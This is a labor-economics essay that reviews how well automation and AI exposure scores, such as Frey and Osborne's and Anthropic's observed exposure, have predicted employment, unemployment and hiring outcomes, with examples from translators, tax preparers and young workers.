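
Michael Handel's 2022 article for BLS tests the rhetoric about automation more than any particular score. He looked up employment in occupations that widely cited books and papers had named as vulnerable to robots and AI. The table shows how employment changed in some of them between 2008 and 2018.

| Occupation | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +49% |
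| Fast food and counter workers | +30% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +9% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | −0.3% |
| Tax preparers | −10% |
| Computer programmers | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −51% |
| All occupations | +7% |

Handel compared ten occupations that earlier computers had probably not affected much, such as translators and truck drivers, with 17 that earlier technology had already changed, such as tax preparers and telemarketers. Employment grew by 13.9% in the ten, about twice as fast as in the whole economy, and by 2.7% in the 17. The weak growth was therefore in occupations where older software, the internet or offshoring could explain it. This fits Coelli and Borland's finding that the older categories predicted more than the new scores.

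The ten occupations are a weak test of predictions about machines that firms could not yet buy. No trucking company could have replaced its drivers in 2018, for example. But some of the machines already existed. Robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale since 2002, and there were almost as many maids and housekeepers in 2018 as ten years earlier. In 2012 a startup demonstrated a machine that supposedly made 350 hamburgers an hour, and some writers expected such machines to eliminate a quarter to half of fast-food jobs by about 2030. Fast-food jobs had instead grown 30% by 2018, which does not rule out the prediction but is a change in the opposite direction.

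Frey and Osborne gave tax preparers a 99% probability of automation. The occupation had grown by 5% between 1999 and 2009, although tax software was already common. It then shrank to 88,400 jobs in 2019 and grew slightly to 90,600 by 2024. Software could probably do much of the calculation, as the score suggested, but the score was a poor predictor of how many preparers there would be.

### Asking workers how automated their jobs are

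Workers surveyed for O*NET rate how automated their current job is, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). A score that identified automatable jobs in 2010 should predict which jobs' ratings rose afterward, even if employment in those jobs did not fall.

Sampson, in *Predicting Job Automation*, compared the 2011 and 2023 ratings for 397 jobs. Frey and Osborne's scores explained 10.5% of the variation in the 2023 ratings, while the 2011 ratings explained 45.9%. Assuming that nothing would change would therefore have predicted the 2023 ratings much better than the scores did. The scores alone explained none of the change from 2011 to 2023, but they helped a little when Sampson also accounted for each job's 2011 rating. Among jobs with the same 2011 rating, a job with a probability of 100% was rated about 0.19 points higher in 2023 than a job with a probability of zero.

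Strangely, the average rating fell, and workers rated 61% of jobs as less automated than before. Sampson suggests that standards changed. Workers who once considered a word processor automation may now consider it ordinary equipment. Another possibility is that the most automated jobs disappeared, since "the automation does not complete surveys". A travel agent replaced by a booking website, for example, cannot report that the job is now fully automated. Surveying workers therefore misses the jobs for which a high automatability score was most accurate.

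High ratings in 2011 also tended to fall later, and low ratings tended to rise. Sampson wonders whether the easy automation was finished, or whether AI had begun to reach skilled work. Some of this pattern may come from the survey. With about 30 people answering for each job, some jobs get unusually high ratings by chance, and those ratings will tend to be lower the next time.

Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson used the same question in an earlier study. Hanson's summary, *Automation*, describes 1,505 reports on 832 types of job between 1999 and 2019. According to Epoch AI, both Frey and Osborne's scores and Brynjolfsson's were associated with rising automation in studies of this kind, but the association disappeared when researchers controlled for ordinary features of the job, such as whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) found that a job's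 initial level of automation was only weakly related to later changes in the number of people doing it, so even a perfect measure of automation might predict employment poorly.

### Scores and unemployment

Employment in an occupation can also grow while many of its workers lose their jobs, for example if firms replace them with people who know the new technology. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore used unemployment benefit records from every US state between 2010 and 2020. They define an occupation's unemployment risk as the number of benefit recipients from that occupation divided by the recipients plus the people employed in it. If 50 former office workers in a state receive benefits and 950 people work in offices there, the unemployment risk for office workers is 5%.

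Frey and Osborne's scores explained 0.1% of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, states and months. The best single score, which Arntz and colleagues made in response to Frey and Osborne's, explained 10.7%. All the scores together explained 29.8%. When Frank and colleagues added all the scores to a model that already included education, skills, state and season, the share explained rose from 57.4% to 75.5%. They interpret this as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment.

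The study shows that the scores contain information about occupations, but not that a higher score means a higher risk of losing one's job. In the full model, Frey and Osborne's score has a negative weight, so among otherwise similar occupations, those they rated more automatable had lower unemployment risk. The score for language models, which hardly any employer used before 2020, also has a negative weight. The data cover only about two dozen broad groups of occupations, and a dozen scores can describe the differences between so few groups fairly well even if some of those differences have nothing to do with machines.

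### Advertisements and translations

Most of these studies cannot separate AI from older software and robots. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2020) tried to do so with online job advertisements in the United States from 2010 onward. They used AI exposure scores to estimate how much of each workplace's work AI might do, then tracked the jobs each workplace advertised. Exposed workplaces advertised more jobs requiring AI skills and fewer other jobs. This held with Webb's and Felten's scores and, less robustly, with Brynjolfsson's. It also held after they accounted for exposure to ordinary software.

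This is some of the best evidence for the scores, because it links them to a change in hiring that other technologies do not easily explain. But when Acemoglu and colleagues looked at whole occupations and industries, they found no detectable effect of AI on employment or wages. Epoch AI looked at other studies and found that broad automation scores were associated with weaker hiring across the economy, while scores focused on AI were not.

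A study of translators comes closer to an experiment. Google introduced neural machine translation for different language pairs at different times in 2016 and 2017. Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) compared online translation work in the pairs that already had it with work in the pairs that did not. The value of transactions in the pairs that had it soon fell by about 30% relative to the others. The fall was concentrated in routine translation. "Transcreation", in which a translator adapts a text such as an advertisement for another culture, did not decline.

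A general slump in freelance work cannot explain the result, because the timing differed between languages. The result suggests that machines took over work that people had been paid to do, although some customers may have corrected the machine's translations themselves. Yet the number of interpreters and translators in the United States grew by 49% between 2008 and 2018. Many of them interpret in person or translate documents that need a professional, and globalization increased demand for both. A score based on translation software could therefore have been accurate for much of the work but misleading about the occupation as a whole.

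Language models seem to have had similar effects on freelancers. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that demand on online labor markets fell by 20% to 50% for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work rose. Customers on these markets buy one piece of work at a time and can stop without dismissing anyone, whereas an employer who wants to stop paying for a task usually has to reorganize somebody's job.

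### Observed exposure

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, tried to improve on exposure scores by including what people already use AI for. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), they call their measure observed exposure. They build it in four steps:

1. They take the 2023 ratings of which O*NET tasks a language model could at least halve the time for.
2. They check which of these tasks appear often enough in records of people using Claude for work.
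3. They give full weight to uses in which Claude does the task with little human involvement, and half weight to uses in which a person works on it with Claude.
4. They average the results over an occupation's tasks, according to how much time each takes.

Suppose a tax preparer spends equal time on five tasks, all feasible according to the 2023 ratings. If the records show Claude completing one task by itself and helping people with another, observed exposure is (1 + ½)/5 = 30%, while the feasible share is 100%.

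In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings count 94% of tasks as feasible for AI, while observed use of Claude covers 33%. Some of this gap exists because the usage data exclude other AI systems. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at about 75%.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 0.6 percentage points less employment growth by 2034 for every additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's observed exposure. The two forecasts agree, but that doesn't show that either is right. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but they found tentative signs that workers aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often.

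### Young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment also concerns young people. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American firms. They sorted occupations by the 2023 exposure scores, among other measures. The first version of the study, published in August 2025, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to workers of the same age in less exposed ones. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with tasks.

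The comparison allows for anything that affects a whole firm, such as a loss of customers. It is less able to rule out causes that affected particular occupations across many firms. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, and many of the young people they would have hired were software developers, whose exposure scores are high. If AI was the main cause, the 2023 scores predicted the occupations in which young people would have trouble finding work. But because developers of all ages share one score, it could not have predicted that a 23-year-old developer would do badly while a 45-year-old did well.

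Researchers looking at the whole labor market have mostly found little effect from AI. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center that regularly checks employment data for such effects, has found no clear sign of them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%.

These findings can all be true, because a large fall in employment for a small group may barely change the national total. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of all employees. If their employment fell by 13%, total employment would fall by 0.26%, which ordinary monthly changes could easily hide. The lack of a national effect is still evidence that AI has not yet replaced a large share of workers, which some readers of the exposure scores had expected it to do.

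AI can also take over work without any job disappearing. In a survey by Epoch AI, one in five workers said that AI does work they would once have given to a colleague. This is automation, but it would not appear in employment figures if the colleague now does something else. It might appear later, if the colleague leaves and the firm does not replace them. The survey also depends on workers' judgment of what they would have done without AI.

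### Why scores and outcomes differ

Some of the scores were wrong. Coelli and Borland note that Frey and Osborne's experts labeled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although O*NET's list of tasks for those jobs includes interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and designing accounting systems. The experts were also told to assume that the necessary data existed, even though collecting information is a large part of many of the jobs they labeled. Frey and Osborne expected work that needs dexterity to be hard to automate, but their model gave such occupations higher probabilities of automation on average. Employment growth matched their expectation better than it matched the scores, since it was slower in the occupations that needed the least dexterity than in those that needed a moderate amount.

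Slow adoption seems a better explanation for the gap in the 2023 scores, because people already use AI for many, though far from all, of the tasks those scores count as feasible. Cost can be part of the reason a technology isn't adopted. BLS cites a review of robotic surgery that found it cost more and took longer than conventional surgery, with no clear advantage. A hospital could decline to buy such a robot for those reasons, rather than because it is slow to adopt useful technology.

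Rising demand can hide automation that has already happened, as it probably did for translators and, in part, for radiologists. But a high risk score can still be wrong when demand rises. Frey and Osborne put personal care aides at high risk, and the number of aides nearly doubled between 2013 and 2018, from 1.14 million to over 2 million. An aging population explains the rising demand, but the score was probably wrong too, because people likely met that demand only because no machine could help a frail person wash and dress.

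A score can also look more accurate than it is when jobs disappear for other reasons. The number of computer programmers fell by 41% between 2008 and 2018, and BLS attributes the further decline it projects mostly to offshoring. A 2008 prediction that software would replace programmers would still seem to have been right.

Employment figures alone cannot separate these explanations, because each of them changes the same total. The table shows what would.

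| Explanation | What researchers would find if it were true | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The score was wrong | Systems fail at the work even with good tools and a generous budget | Tests on a random sample of the occupation's tasks |
| Adoption is slow | Systems pass the tests, but few firms use them | Records of AI use in each firm, linked to its payroll |
| AI costs too much | Firms try it and stop, or start when the price falls | The full cost of each acceptable piece of work, including checking |
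| Demand rose | People spend less time on each piece of work, but there are more pieces | Counts of returns, scans or translations, with the hours spent on each |
| Something else changed | Similar firms without AI changed in the same way | A comparison group, as in the translation study |

*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) links exposure scores to new claims for unemployment benefits and tracks those claims by age, gender and ethnicity. Claims data appear much sooner than annual employment statistics, so they should quickly show a wave of layoffs in exposed occupations. But people who were never hired often cannot claim benefits, so if firms adjust mainly by hiring fewer beginners, claims could stay flat while young people's job prospects get worse. Claims also do not show whether the former employer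 used AI.

For tax preparers, a good study would follow several hundred accounting firms for a few years. It would record when each firm began using a system such as Tax AI, how many returns it filed, how many hours people spent on each, and how many preparers of each age it employed and hired. It would also test the system on a sample of each firm's returns. If hours per return fell by half while the number of preparers stayed the same, the number of returns would show whether work from new clients had made up for the hours saved. If hours did not fall, the tests would show whether the system had failed or the firms had hardly used it. The researchers would need to publish their scores for each task before the study began, so that they could not adjust them afterward to match the results.
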